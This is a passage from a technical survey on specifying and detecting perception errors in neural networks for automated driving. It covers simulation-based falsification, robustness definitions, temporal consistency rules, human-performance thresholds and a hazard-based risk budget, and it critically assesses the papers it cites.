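| 31 mph | 56 m | Car in the middle, missed | −24.38 | Crash |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Car moved to the left | 12.41 | Safe |
| 28 mph | 50 m | Car missed | 9.93 | Safe |
| 24 mph | 35 m | Car missed | 7.40 | Safe |
| 25 mph | 45 m | Car missed | 7.67 | Safe |

If the robustness is in metres, a value of −24.60 means the car went 24.6 metres past the point of impact, presumably because the simulation does not stop at a collision.

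The two runs from 27 mph and 45 metres are the most convincing evidence that the network's output caused the crash. They have the same speed, distance and brightness, and differ only in the car's sideways position in the picture. AlexNet tended to recognise cars in either lane and to miss them in the middle of the road. Dreossi and colleagues suggest that its training may have included too few pictures of cars there.

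The last three rows show benign misperceptions, which would have been hard to identify in advance. At constant speed, the car that starts at 24 mph, 35 metres from the obstacle, would reach it in 3.3 seconds. The car that starts at 25 mph, 40 metres away, would take 3.6 seconds, yet it crashed and the first car did not.

Inception-v3 made a different kind of harmless error. It missed a car in one picture, corresponding to a distance of 4.88 metres, but recognised the car in similar pictures. The controller uses the camera only beyond 30 metres, so the miss had no effect. From 4.88 metres, the controlled car crashes at any starting speed from 4 to 40 mph, even with perfect perception. In a count based on labels, this miss and AlexNet's miss at 40 metres would each be one error.

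These results are mainly of historical interest. AlexNet dates from 2012, and neither network was built for driving. Each test also paired a starting state with a single image, whereas a real camera supplies many images a second, and a network that misses a car at 40 metres may detect it at 38. The experiment shows that the method can separate grave errors from benign ones in a simple system, but it does not estimate how often either kind occurs on a road.

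A second study used sequences of images. Dreossi and colleagues trained a small network to recognise cows on 800 road images and validated it on another 200, where its accuracy was 0.95, or about ten errors. They connected it to the brakes of a car in a driving simulator, then varied the cow's sideways position by up to 4 metres either way, its rotation and the amount of red in the image. Some of the network's misses clustered in one part of this space, and most runs with such images ended in a collision with the cow.

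The accuracy figure did not reveal that cluster because it averages over whatever images are in the validation set. But the second study left out the always-right and always-wrong classifiers, which weakens it. Without a run with perfect perception, a collision alone does not show that the network caused it, since the car might have been too fast or too close to stop anyway.

### Why the region is not a specification

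Seshia and colleagues, two of whom helped to invent the method, acknowledge that the region only guides the search. The experiments show why it cannot serve as a specification for the network. Engineers who required the network to classify every image in the region correctly would still need to define "correctly". The requirement would also be stricter than necessary for safety, because the network was wrong at 28 mph and 50 metres and the car still stopped in time.

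The search also has limited coverage. The region limits speeds and distances, but the search within it covers only one desert road with one car. It doesn't include rain or a lorry parked across both lanes. If the search finds no crash, engineers learn only about the pictures it tried. Dreossi and colleagues say that nobody can expect to prove such systems correct.

### The simulator as the specification

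In the braking experiments, the program that made each picture also determined the right answer. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, make this an explicit rule. They treat a simulator as a function g that turns a list of settings s, such as the number and positions of pedestrians, into an image g(s). The perception component p has to work backwards from the image to the settings:

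p(g(s)) = s for every s

An output is then an error if it differs from the settings that produced the image. Since exact recovery may be too much to ask, the paper also gives a version with a tolerance ε:

‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε for every s

The double bars denote a distance between two lists of settings. Engineers may also leave out settings that do not matter, such as decorative details. If they prove the property, they can reuse the perception component with different driving rules and need to recheck only the part that makes the decisions.

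This is a formal specification that covers every image the simulator can produce, but it can be impossible to meet when different scenes look the same. Suppose two lists of settings, s₁ and s₂, give the same image. The component must then give the same output for both, and that output can be within ε of each only if s₁ and s₂ are no more than 2ε apart. Girard-Satabin and colleagues state that a tolerance removes the need for every image to have a unique list of settings, but this is true only if the lists that share an image are nearly the same.

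The pedestrian hidden behind a lorry violates this condition, because a tolerance wide enough to cover the scenes with and without that person would also allow the component to miss a pedestrian in plain view. Engineers could require the component to recover only visible pedestrians, but they would then have to decide how much of a person must be visible. Using a single number ε requires similar decisions, such as how many metres of position error count as much as one missed pedestrian.

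The specification also depends on the quality of the simulator, because it defines a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws as one. A component could meet the specification perfectly and still fail to recognise real people. Girard-Satabin and colleagues therefore want simulated images to be realistic and varied, but they offer no formal test for either.

So far the idea has been tried only on a very simple task. The "simulator" was a short script that drew white one-pixel obstacles on a small black image, and a network had to output "change direction" if any obstacle lay in the bottom half. Even at 9 by 9 pixels there are 2⁸¹ possible images, too many to test one by one, though a solver program can in principle reason about all of them together. The abstract claims a formal proof that the network never fails, but the 2019 text leaves the experimental results to a later version.

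The example also avoids the problem of having no formal specification. A programmer could compute the correct answer in one line, without training a network, by checking whether any pixel in the bottom half is white. For a realistic road scene, the solver would need the whole simulator as a mathematical formula. The tool that accompanies the paper translates neural networks into formulas, but not yet simulators.

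### Learning to recognise the condition

Some requirements can be stated exactly for a network's output but not for its input. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, studied an Audi network that takes a camera image and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. One of their requirements is that the network must never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Steering far to the left is a simple inequality on the output, but nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels.

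The proposed solution is to train a second network, an input characteriser, to recognise the condition. People label images according to whether the road bends right, and the characteriser learns to reproduce their labels from the values in one of the last layers of the driving network, rather than from the image itself. A solver can then search for a set of values in that layer for which the characteriser outputs "bends right" and the driving network outputs "steer far left". If there is none, the requirement holds, as long as the characteriser is always correct. Analysing only the last layers keeps the problem small enough to solve.

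If the solver searches every possible set of neuron values, it finds failures that no real image could cause. Cheng and colleagues therefore record the range of values that each neuron takes on the training images, and sometimes the range of differences between neighbouring neurons, and restrict the solver to those ranges. If a neuron stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 in training, the proof covers only that interval, so a monitor in the car has to warn whenever a value falls outside it.

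Cheng and colleagues allow for the characteriser's mistakes by defining γ as the probability that an image has the property but the characteriser misses it. The proof does not cover such images, so they claim a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided that the driving network behaves safely on every training image that the characteriser missed.

This guarantee can sound stronger than it is, because γ is a share of all images, not just those that show a bend. If 1 per cent of images show a sharp right-hand bend and the characteriser never recognises one, γ is 0.01 and the guarantee is 99 per cent, although the proof covers none of the bends. The share of bends that the characteriser misses would be a more useful figure.

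With this method, Cheng and colleagues proved that, within the recorded ranges, the Audi network would not suggest steering far left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it would never suggest going straight on there, and they suspect the network itself was the reason. For other conditions, the method failed earlier. A characteriser trained to recognise vehicles in neighbouring lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to the last layers keeping only the information the driving network needs for its output.

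That failure matters for safety because an analyst would especially want to know how the network behaves when there is a vehicle alongside, and the method could not express that condition for that network. The method also still needs a definition of misclassification. Nobody has to define it for the driving network, but the proof depends on the characteriser never misclassifying, and that is again judged against a set of human labels.

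### VerifAI and its successors

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) turned simulation-based falsification into a general software toolkit. The user supplies a simulator, the code for the perception component and the controller, and a requirement for the whole system. The user can describe the possible scenes in Scenic, a language in which a short program can stand for many similar scenes, such as those with a second car anywhere from 5 to 8 metres behind the first. VerifAI then searches these scenes for violations of the requirement. Like the 2017 method, it handles the lack of a perception specification by checking the system's behaviour instead.

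In one example, a simulated car must steer around a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. A neural network estimates the distance to the cones, and the car starts to change lanes when they are less than 15 metres away. The search varied the positions and orientations of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the speed and reaction time of the approaching car. When the broken-down vehicle behind the cones was orange, the network failed to detect them, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Nobody had to define a missed cone as an error beforehand, because the crash revealed it.

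In another example, the toolkit generated a picture of two cars and the network detected only one. There was no driving simulation this time, so the output counted as an error only because the program had drawn two cars. VerifAI can add such pictures to the network's training data, in which case the unstated rule determines what the network is trained to output as well as what counts as an error.

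The toolkit can also reproduce accidents that involve no misperception. One of its test scenes follows a collision in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017, when a driver turning left hit an automated car going straight. Two lanes of stopped traffic hid the cars from each other until just before the impact. A camera system that reported no car ahead would have described its image correctly. A system-level search finds crashes like this as readily as any other, so someone has to work out afterwards whether perception was at fault.

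The more recent driving benchmark *ScenicRules* (2026) combines Scenic programs with specifications that have several objectives. The objectives could include a rule against needless braking, which could expose false alarms that a rule against collisions cannot.

Falsification has become one step in longer procedures. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the possible starting states into cells and first searches each cell for a failure, because this step takes the least computation. A model called a perception surrogate replaces the camera and produces the controller's observations. Simple uniform sampling found most of the failing runs. This step requires only a record of which runs failed, not a definition of a perception error. But the failures are found using the surrogate, so they are informative about the real system only if the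 surrogate behaves like the real camera.

Some researchers have gone back to specifying the component. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) object that VerifAI and most similar tools treat the system as one block, so engineers have to repeat all their tests whenever they retrain the network. They also object that a search for failures does not show how probable a failure is. Their tool returns to assume-guarantee reasoning and gives each part of the system a contract. In their emergency-braking example, the perception system must output a distance accurate to within a fixed bound. The controller must brake fully if that distance is too short, and full braking must slow the car by a given amount.

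The perception system in this example takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system. The manufacturers guarantee the radar for sufficiently wide vehicles and the laser for clear air, but nobody guarantees the camera. Suppose the true distance is 40 metres, the radar reads 39 and the laser 41. If the camera reads 200, the median is 41, and if it reads 0, the median is 39. When both guarantees apply, the result is accurate no matter how wrong the camera is. Both applied in 35 per cent of the simulated conditions, so Vin and colleagues could prove that part and spend all their testing time on the rest.

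At a confidence level of 99.8 per cent, Vin and colleagues could show after eight hours of testing that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 per cent, compared with 91.55 per cent when the system was tested as one block for the same time. The improvement does not come from a better understanding of the camera, because the simulated camera contains no neural network and processes no images. It takes the true distance from the simulator and adds a small random error, so it can never overlook a car. Vin and colleagues also leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Their contract states how accurate a distance has to be once the system has found a vehicle, but not when the system should have found one, which is harder to define.

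## Requirements that compare outputs with each other or with human performance

Some faults in a perception component can be detected without a label or a crash. Suppose a network reports a car in one video frame, misses it in the next and reports it again in the third. Cars do not vanish for a fraction of a second, so at least one of the three outputs is almost certainly wrong. An engineer can write this as a rule and check it on any amount of unlabelled video. Like the height limit for pedestrians, the rule is a partial specification, but it compares outputs with each other instead of testing each one alone.

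### Robustness to small changes

A large body of work concerns robustness, the requirement that a small change to the input should not change the output. In their survey, Seshia and colleagues first define it around a single image x with the correct label y:

μ(δ) < β ⇒ C(x + δ) = y

Here C is the component, δ is a change to the pixel values, μ(δ) is the size of that change, and β is the size below which changes should not matter. Under this requirement, called local robustness, if C correctly labels a photograph "car", it must still do so after a very slight change to every pixel. In *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) fit many published definitions into one scheme with three choices: which altered images to allow, how far they may be from the original, and which change in the output counts as a failure.

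Local robustness still needs a label for x. Global robustness does without one, because it only requires similar images to get similar outputs:

μ(x₁ − x₂) < β ⇒ C(x₁) ≈ C(x₂), for all x₁ and x₂

Read strictly, this requirement is too strong for a network that answers only "car" or "no car". A photograph of a car can be turned into a photograph of the empty road by changing one pixel by one shade at a time. Each step is smaller than any useful β, so each pair of neighbouring images must get the same answer, and therefore the first and last images must too. Any two images can be connected this way, so only a network that gives every image the same answer can meet the requirement. Seshia and colleagues leave the meaning of ≈ open, which helps when the output is a distance, because it can change gradually from 40 metres to 41, but doesn't help here because there is no intermediate answer between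 "car" and "no car".

Pixel distance is also a poor guide to what matters on a road. Turning a distant traffic light from green to red alters a few dozen pixels, while a passing cloud may alter nearly all of them. Seshia and colleagues therefore propose semantic robustness, which compares scenes. If g turns a description of a scene s into an image, as the simulator did in *CAMUS*, the requirement is

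s ≈ s′ ⇒ C(g(s)) ≈ C(g(s′))

*CAMUS* requires the component to recover the scene correctly, whereas semantic robustness only requires it to treat similar scenes alike. Someone has to decide which scenes are similar, and in 2018 Seshia and colleagues thought most of this work was still to be done. The argument about small steps also applies here. If a car moves 10 centimetres further away in each scene, it eventually becomes too small to see, so the right answer has to change at some point.

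A related property, semantic invariance, divides images into groups and requires the same output for every image in a group. Seshia and colleagues suggest that a car detector's output should not depend on the car's position or size in the image. That is reasonable for a network that classifies photographs. It could be dangerous in the braking system, where the network has to report whether there is a car ahead, because the output should change when a car moves from the vehicle's own lane to a parking bay.

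All these properties except local robustness concern pairs of outputs. If the property is sound, a violation means that at least one output in the pair is wrong, but an analyst needs the ground truth for one of the two images to find out which.

### Consistency over time

Nearby frames of a video usually show similar scenes, so a model's outputs on them can be compared with each other. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) turn expectations about video into short programs called model assertions. A model assertion takes a model's recent inputs and outputs and returns a score, where 0 means no fault was found. The assertion for flickering objects allows an object to appear or disappear once within a set time, but not to do both. If that time is one second, a car that disappears at 3.0 seconds and returns at 3.1 violates the assertion.

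Kang and colleagues tested several assertions on street video, driving data, television news and heart recordings. For each assertion, they examined by hand a random sample of 50 flagged cases, and found that between 88 and 100 per cent contained a real error by the model. The assertion for flickering vehicles found real model errors in 48 of 50 cases, and the other two were caused by the step that matches boxes between frames. Some of the errors had higher confidence scores than 94 per cent of all boxes, so a search for uncertain outputs would have missed them. This is good evidence that flagged outputs deserve attention, but it does not show how many errors the assertions missed, because nobody examined a sample of the outputs that passed.

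The same rule can produce training labels. When a car's box briefly disappears, a program can fill it in by averaging the car's positions in the neighbouring frames. Kang and colleagues retrained a detector partly on such boxes, and its mean average precision on night-time street video rose from 34.4 to 49.9 per cent with no new human labels. But a filled-in box is a guess. When a pedestrian walks behind a lamp post, the camera cannot see them for a moment, and a component that reports only what is visible makes an error under this rule.

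*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) presents a formal language for such rules. This spatio-temporal perception logic adds objects, classes, confidence scores and bounding boxes to the kind of temporal logic used for the braking requirement. The paper's motivating example is the 2018 crash in Tempe in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. Several sensors had detected her, but the perception system never settled on one class for her, so the vehicle could not predict her path. One of the paper's rules therefore requires the system to assign each new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears.

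Hekmatnejad and colleagues tried the rule on six consecutive frames from KITTI, using the outputs of a detector called SqueezeDet. The detector labeled a person on a bicycle as a cyclist in the first two frames and as a pedestrian in the third, which violates the rule. The fifth frame violates it again, but the coordinates suggest a different cause. The detector seems to have lost the cyclist, and the cyclist's identifier went to the box around a pedestrian. Errors in assigning identifiers can therefore violate a rule about classes, and an analyst who reads every violation as a misclassification will sometimes fault the wrong part of the system. Where the rule is too strict, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest requiring the right class in, say, four frames out of five.

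Even a short rule can change its meaning when someone formalizes it. One of their requirements is that each object in a frame must still exist in the next two frames, if these come within a second. With the variables renamed, their formula is

□ ∀a@k. [new(a) ⇒ □((τ − k ≤ 1 ∧ F − k ≤ 2) ⇒ ∃b. b = a)]

The box □ means "at all times", like G earlier. The variable a stands for any object in the current frame, and k records when that frame occurred, so τ − k is the number of seconds since then and F − k is the number of frames. The last part requires some object b in the later frame to have the same identifier as a. The condition new(a) means that a was absent from the previous frame, so the formula checks only objects that have just appeared. If a detector tracks a car for ten frames, loses it for one and finds it again, the formula can hold although the English sentence is false.

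Under another rule, an object that a component reports with high confidence, away from the edges of the image, may disappear in the next frame only if another object is hiding it. Consistency rules like this can test the ground truth as well as the component. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied the rule to KITTI's human labels, treating them as a component's output, and found inconsistent uses of the label "largely occluded" in 17 of the 21 video sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the program took less than two seconds to find three such frames.

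These checks ran on recordings. *PerceMon* (2021) is a tool that checks rules in a closely related logic while the perception system is running.

### Consistency between sensors and in space

Engineers can also compare two sensors that observe the same scene. One of Kang and colleagues' assertions projects the three-dimensional boxes from a lidar detector onto the camera image and checks whether they overlap the boxes from a camera detector. If they do not, at least one detector is wrong. In the hand check, 49 of 50 flagged cases contained a real error. Kang and colleagues print a simple version of the program that counts only lidar boxes with no matching camera box, so it reports no fault if the lidar detector misses a pedestrian that the camera detector finds.

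Some of Hekmatnejad and colleagues' rules use the lidar points directly. One requires the box around a detected car to contain at least one lidar point unless something hides the car. They found a scene in nuScenes where a car passes behind another and its box remains for two frames, although the hidden car appears in neither the lidar nor the camera data. They acknowledge that a tracking system may be right to keep the box, but they also show how to formalize this as an error. As with the pedestrian behind the lorry, an analyst has to decide whether the component should describe the world or only what its sensors currently show.

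Another of their rules can expose a false negative. It requires that a car driving towards the vehicle in the current frame was also present, further away, in the previous one. In a second nuScenes scene, a car had no lidar points and no box at first, then had both in the next frame. The rule revealed the earlier miss only because the car eventually got a box.

### A component that never reports anything

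A car relying on a network that always outputs "no car" would drive into the first stationary vehicle it met, yet the network satisfies many of these requirements. It satisfies local robustness around every photograph of an empty road, and global robustness, semantic robustness and semantic invariance everywhere. Its detections never flicker or change class, because it makes none. If the lidar and camera detectors both report nothing, they agree perfectly. Most of the logical rules above begin with "for every object", so an empty list satisfies them too.

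Kang and colleagues acknowledge that assertions may not completely specify correctness. A useless component can pass a check that only compares outputs, because the check doesn't require any of them to be right. Labels can supply that requirement. If a photograph is labelled "car" and a change should not affect the answer, the altered photograph must also count as a car. Invariance can then extend one label to thousands of unlabelled images, but someone must decide how much change to allow. For example, a component should still detect a car through thin frost on a windscreen, but thick frost may excuse a miss.

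### Human tolerance as the limit

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human performance to set that limit. They argue that if an alteration to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the component's decisions either. They express this as two requirements that a program can check.

Both need a measure of how much an image has changed to a human eye. The settings of the software that makes the alteration will not do, because brightening a dark photograph can reveal a car while brightening a bright one can wash it out. Hu and colleagues instead use two existing measures of image quality. The visual signal-to-noise ratio (VSNR) is infinite when people cannot see the change. Visual information fidelity (VIF) compares an altered image with its original and gives 1 for perfect quality, less for a worse image, and more than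 1 for an improved one. The visual change between an original x and its altered version x′ is then

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR = ∞ or VIF > 1, and otherwise 1 − VIF

The measure ranges from 0 for an invisible change or an improvement to 1 for the loss of all visual information. In the paper's examples, two altered versions of a photograph score 0.507 and 0.985. The measure suits noise, blur and changes in colour, brightness or contrast, but not changes in geometry, such as a rotated camera or a car in a different place.

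Correctness-preservation requires the component to perform at least as well on altered images as on the originals, as long as the alteration stays within the range that people tolerate:

m(C, T, P_c) ≥ m(C, T, P)

T gives the true output for each image, P is the distribution of original images, and P_c is the distribution of altered images with Δv ≤ t_c. The limit t_c comes from an experiment with people. The function m measures performance, such as accuracy, so this requirement needs labels.

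Prediction-preservation needs none. It uses the similarity of the component's outputs before and after the change:

s = 1 − E[d(C(x), C(x′))]

For a classifier, d is 0 if the two outputs are the same and 1 if they differ, and E is the average over pairs of images, so s is the share of answers that stay the same. The requirement is

s(Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(Δv ≤ ε)

The left side covers all alterations up to a second human limit, t_p. The right side covers only the slightest alterations, up to a small value ε. Hu and colleagues use these slight alterations as the baseline because comparing each original with itself would always give 100 per cent, which may be an unattainable target.

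The paper's own small example shows that a network can satisfy correctness-preservation while being wrong two times out of three. ResNet50, a widely used network, classifies three original photographs and six versions with altered brightness. It is right on one of the originals and two of the altered images, so its accuracy is 33 per cent in both cases and it meets the requirement. It fails prediction-preservation because it keeps all of its answers under the slightest changes but only five of six overall. If each photograph has two altered versions, these figures fit only if the answer that caused this failure changed from one wrong label to another.

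People determine only the range of alterations, while the required level of performance comes from the component itself. A network that always answers "no car" meets both requirements as long as cars are equally common among the original and altered images. The paper's title suggests more than its formulas require, because the component may miss a car in the original and in every altered version even though a person sees it clearly. Hu and colleagues present the requirements as covering reliability, which is one part of correctness, so an analyst who uses them needs a separate requirement for accuracy on the original images.

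The requirements also apply to averages over many images. They can show that a component has become less accurate in frost, but labels still determine which of its individual outputs are errors.

### The experiment with human participants

To find the limits, Hu and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant saw an ImageNet photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask of random noise, and then chose between "car" and "not car". Helped by CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision, the researchers chose eight alterations to the images: changes to the colour channels (RGB), contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression and Gaussian noise.

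Each alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged each image. Across all alterations, this gave 40,000 answers on altered images and 40,000 on originals. No participant saw two versions of the same photograph, because remembering one would have helped with the other. The human consistency figures therefore compare different people's answers, while the network's figures compare the same network's answers to both versions.

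The researchers then sorted the pairs by visual change and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse. They measured accuracy for t_c and the share of answers that matched those on the original images for t_p. They repeated the experiment for four alterations with CIFAR-10, a set of very small, blurry images. The table gives some of the resulting limits.

| Alteration | t_c, ImageNet | t_p, ImageNet | t_c, CIFAR-10 | t_p, CIFAR-10 |
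|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | not tested |

For brightness, the paper's text gives limits of 0.80 for correctness and 0.86 for consistency, which differ slightly from those in the table. A program that checks the requirement needs a single value, because an image with a visual change of 0.85 is within the table's limit for correctness but outside the text's.

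People tolerated blur up to a Δv of 0.98 but colour jitter only up to 0.48. Hu and colleagues introduced Δv as a general measure that does not depend on the kind of alteration, but if it fully captured how hard an image has become to recognise, the two limits should be about the same. Each kind of alteration therefore needs its own experiment.

The limits also depend on the number of participants, because a larger experiment can detect smaller drops and would tend to find the first statistically significant one at a smaller visual change. The tolerated range may therefore include visual changes that caused a drop too small for this experiment to detect.

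Hu and colleagues checked whether the limits depend on the particular photographs. They drew two random subsets, each with 60 per cent of the images, fitted a curve of human performance to each, and compared these curves with the one for all the images. For all eight alterations the confidence intervals overlapped, which they take as evidence that the limits carry over to other images from the same source. This evidence is fairly weak because both subsets are part of the full set they were compared with, and smaller samples have wider intervals that overlap more easily. A new group of images and participants would be a better test. The two halves of the table show that the limits do not carry over between sources, so ImageNet's limits are a poor guide to those for a particular car's camera.

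### Thirteen networks and a test that is hard to pass

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence. This sounds like a damning result, but the details for ResNet50 under Gaussian noise make it less so. The network's accuracy was 99.53 per cent on the originals and 99.08 per cent on the noisy images, an estimated gap of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To pass, a network needs

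gap + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0

For ResNet50 the left side is 0.0045 + 0.0100 = 0.0145, so the network fails the test. But the gap of 0.0045 is smaller than its standard deviation, and the same data would not establish at this confidence level that the network does worse on noisy images. The test therefore establishes neither compliance nor a violation.

ResNet50 could hardly have passed. With a standard deviation of 0.0061, it would have needed to be about one percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on the originals, which would put its accuracy above 100 per cent. A more precise estimate could settle the matter either way. As the paper describes the procedure, the standard deviation is the spread between 200 batches of 50 images. The average over all the batches should be more reliable than any one of them, and may well confirm a real gap.

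The burden of proof also differs between people and networks. An alteration counts as tolerable unless the data show that people do worse with it, whereas a network fails unless the data show that it does not do worse. Both choices make the requirement stricter. Putting the burden on the network is sensible for safety, but the finding that no model passed does not mean that every model was shown to be less reliable than people.

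The sizes of the gaps are more informative than the verdicts. The gaps were mostly below half a percentage point on ImageNet and larger on CIFAR-10, where the worst were those of a network called RLAT under changes of contrast, at about 8 points for accuracy and 10 for consistency. The two requirements also revealed different weaknesses. Under JPEG compression, one of the seven CIFAR-10 networks ranked second for preserving accuracy and last for preserving its answers. Hu and colleagues use such cases to argue that their method finds problems that standard benchmarks miss. This seems right, although they overstate one case. They write that RLAT ranks last for every alteration, but in their table it ranks fifth of seven for accuracy under JPEG compression and first for consistency.

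### Comparing accuracy with people directly

Some of the same researchers removed the main weakness of the 2022 requirements in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), which compares the network's performance with people's at every level of alteration. They collected answers from 7,718 participants on 14 kinds of alteration. The participants again had 200 milliseconds per image, but chose among 16 classes instead of two.

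For people and for each network, the researchers plotted accuracy against visual change from 0 to 1 and measured the area under the curve, which is the average accuracy over the whole range. Their main index is

HMRI = 1 − A_lead / A_human

A_human is the area under the human curve, and A_lead is the part of that area above the network's curve. An index of 1 means that the network is at least as accurate as the average participant at every level. A standard ResNet-50 under median blur had an area of 0.532 and an index of 0.635, which implies a human area of about 0.84. After the researchers retrained the network on altered images, its area rose to 0.694 and its index to 0.828.

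A network that always gives the same answer scores poorly on this index. With 16 equally common classes, it is right one time in 16, and its index under median blur would be about 0.07. But Shen and colleagues also calculate the index for consistency, without labels, and the same network would get a perfect score of 1 on that version.

Under Gaussian noise, three of the 21 networks in the study reached 1 for consistency, but none did for accuracy. All of the networks were more consistent than people when the alterations were slight. This comparison favors the networks, because the human answers again came from different people, who sometimes disagree about an unaltered photograph, while a network always gives the same answer for the same photograph.

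Shen and colleagues also found that people coped about equally well with four kinds of random noise, whereas how close most networks came to human performance depended on the kind of noise. Engineers can therefore save money by using the human data for one kind of noise for the others too, but they still have to test the network on each kind.

### A 200-millisecond glance as the standard

Hu and colleagues limit the viewing time to make the comparison fair. When an image is shown briefly and then masked, the brain has little time to send signals back and forth and re-examine what it saw, which makes its processing more like that of the many image classifiers that process an image in a single pass. This is a good reason to limit viewing time when comparing two visual systems, but a safety requirement doesn't aim to be fair to the network.

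Human performance after a 200-millisecond glance may be too lenient a safety standard. A driver usually watches a car ahead for several seconds, moves their eyes, and expects cars on a road, so they might recognise a car through heavier frost than a participant who briefly sees an unfamiliar photograph. The tolerated range would then be wider, and the component would have to meet the requirement on harder images. A car at 50 km/h covers nearly 3 metres in 200 milliseconds, but its perception component receives several frames in that time. The right experiment for emergency braking would probably show participants short video clips of roads and give them as much time as the system has before it must brake.

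The 2022 requirements also do not apply beyond the human limit, so a component can satisfy them and still miss every pedestrian in fog too thick for people to see through. A vehicle that drives in such fog still endangers those pedestrians. Networks can sometimes outperform people in conditions this poor. In Shen and colleagues' study, three networks were more accurate than people under very heavy Gaussian noise, with a visual change above 0.85. Safety analysts could reasonably require components to outperform people in such conditions, or require the vehicle to slow down when its camera image deteriorates that far.

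Both studies cover only whole-image classification. Hu and colleagues also define their requirements for object detection, with average precision as the measure of performance, but they did not test detection in their experiment. Extending the experiment to detection would be difficult because a person cannot draw boxes around six pedestrians after a 200-millisecond glance. Researchers would have to ask a simpler question, such as whether there was a pedestrian on the left.

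Requirements based on human performance are even harder to define for lidar and radar. People do not perceive a road as laser returns or radar echoes, so they have no everyday skill for the component to match. Researchers could show participants a picture of the points, but performance would then depend on how the points were drawn and how much practice the participants had. VIF was also designed for photographs of natural scenes. Engineers can still compare these sensors' outputs over time or with a camera's, and use labels to catch objects that every sensor misses.

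## Errors defined by the hazards they can cause

In a hazard-based analysis, engineers start from the crashes they want to prevent, work out which misperceptions could lead to them, and count only those as errors. If a network loses a car for one frame, it breaks the rule against flickering whether the car is parked in a side street 100 metres away or standing 15 metres ahead in the vehicle's own lane, but a hazard-based analysis treats these two misses differently. The braking study described earlier found harmful misses by trying out pictures in a simulator, whereas Salay and colleagues define them in advance in a safety-case template called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP).

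### From a missed object to a hazardous pattern

ISCaP's basic unit is the frame misperception pattern. A frame is one sensor input and the component's output for it, and the pattern is a rule that gives a set of wrong outputs for each possible ground truth. For example, Salay and colleagues use FN₂₀ for the pattern of missed objects within 20 metres. If a pedestrian is 12 metres away and a car is 60 metres away, an output that omits the pedestrian fits the pattern, but one that omits only the car does not. If there is nothing within 20 metres, no output can fit the pattern.

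An error in a single frame seldom causes a crash, so ISCaP combines frame patterns into patterns for whole drives. The pattern 30FN₂₀ covers every drive in which at least 30 per cent of the frames match FN₂₀.

A hazardous misperception pattern pairs a misperception pattern with a driving scenario in which it would be dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle is waiting to turn left across the path of an oncoming car that could not stop in time. The pattern includes every sequence of misperceptions that would make the vehicle turn too early, such as missing the oncoming car for several frames or misjudging its speed. The same misses would not fit the hazardous pattern if the vehicle were parked. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a single frame whether an output is hazardous, because that depends on the neighbouring frames and on what the vehicle is doing.

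### Exposure, misperception rate and crash rate

The main claim in an ISCaP argument is an upper bound on the probability that a randomly chosen frame of driving is a crash caused by misperception. It assumes that the other parts of the vehicle work as designed. The analyst divides this bound among the hazards:

total bound = residual + Σ (exposure × misperception rate × crash rate)

The sum includes a term for each hazardous misperception pattern. For each pattern, the exposure is the probability that a frame ends a drive of the relevant scenario. The misperception rate is the share of those drives that contain the dangerous sequence, and the crash rate is the share of drives with that sequence that end in a crash. If two patterns overlap, the analyst creates a separate pattern for the overlap so that no drive counts twice.

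The residual covers crashes that fit none of the patterns. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating it from a United States list of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes, which leaves a residual of 0.6 per cent. They acknowledge that this assumes data about human drivers also apply to automated ones. The assumption is weak for perception, since a network may miss something that almost any driver would notice, such as an overturned lorry in daylight.

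ISCaP splits the misperception rate further by conditions that affect what the sensors record but not how the vehicle moves:

misperception rate = Σ (rate under the condition × share of scenario drives with that condition)

Poor light and unusual vehicle colours are examples. Rain is less clear-cut because it also makes roads slippery. The share of drives with rain has to be the share within the scenario, and rain is much more common in a scenario about slippery roads than in driving as a whole.

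In *Self-Driving Car Safety Quantification via Component-Level Analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues had already combined statistics about a perception system with statistics about its operating conditions, in a simple braking example. ISCaP adds the split by perceptual conditions and extends the approach to any number of hazards.

### A worked risk budget

Engineers can use the product in either direction. Starting from a target for the whole vehicle, they can work out what the perception component must achieve. Suppose the target for one hazard is 10⁻⁸ per frame, the exposure is 10⁻³, and the analyst cautiously sets the crash rate to 1. The misperception rate may then be at most

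10⁻⁸ / (10⁻³ × 1) = 10⁻⁵

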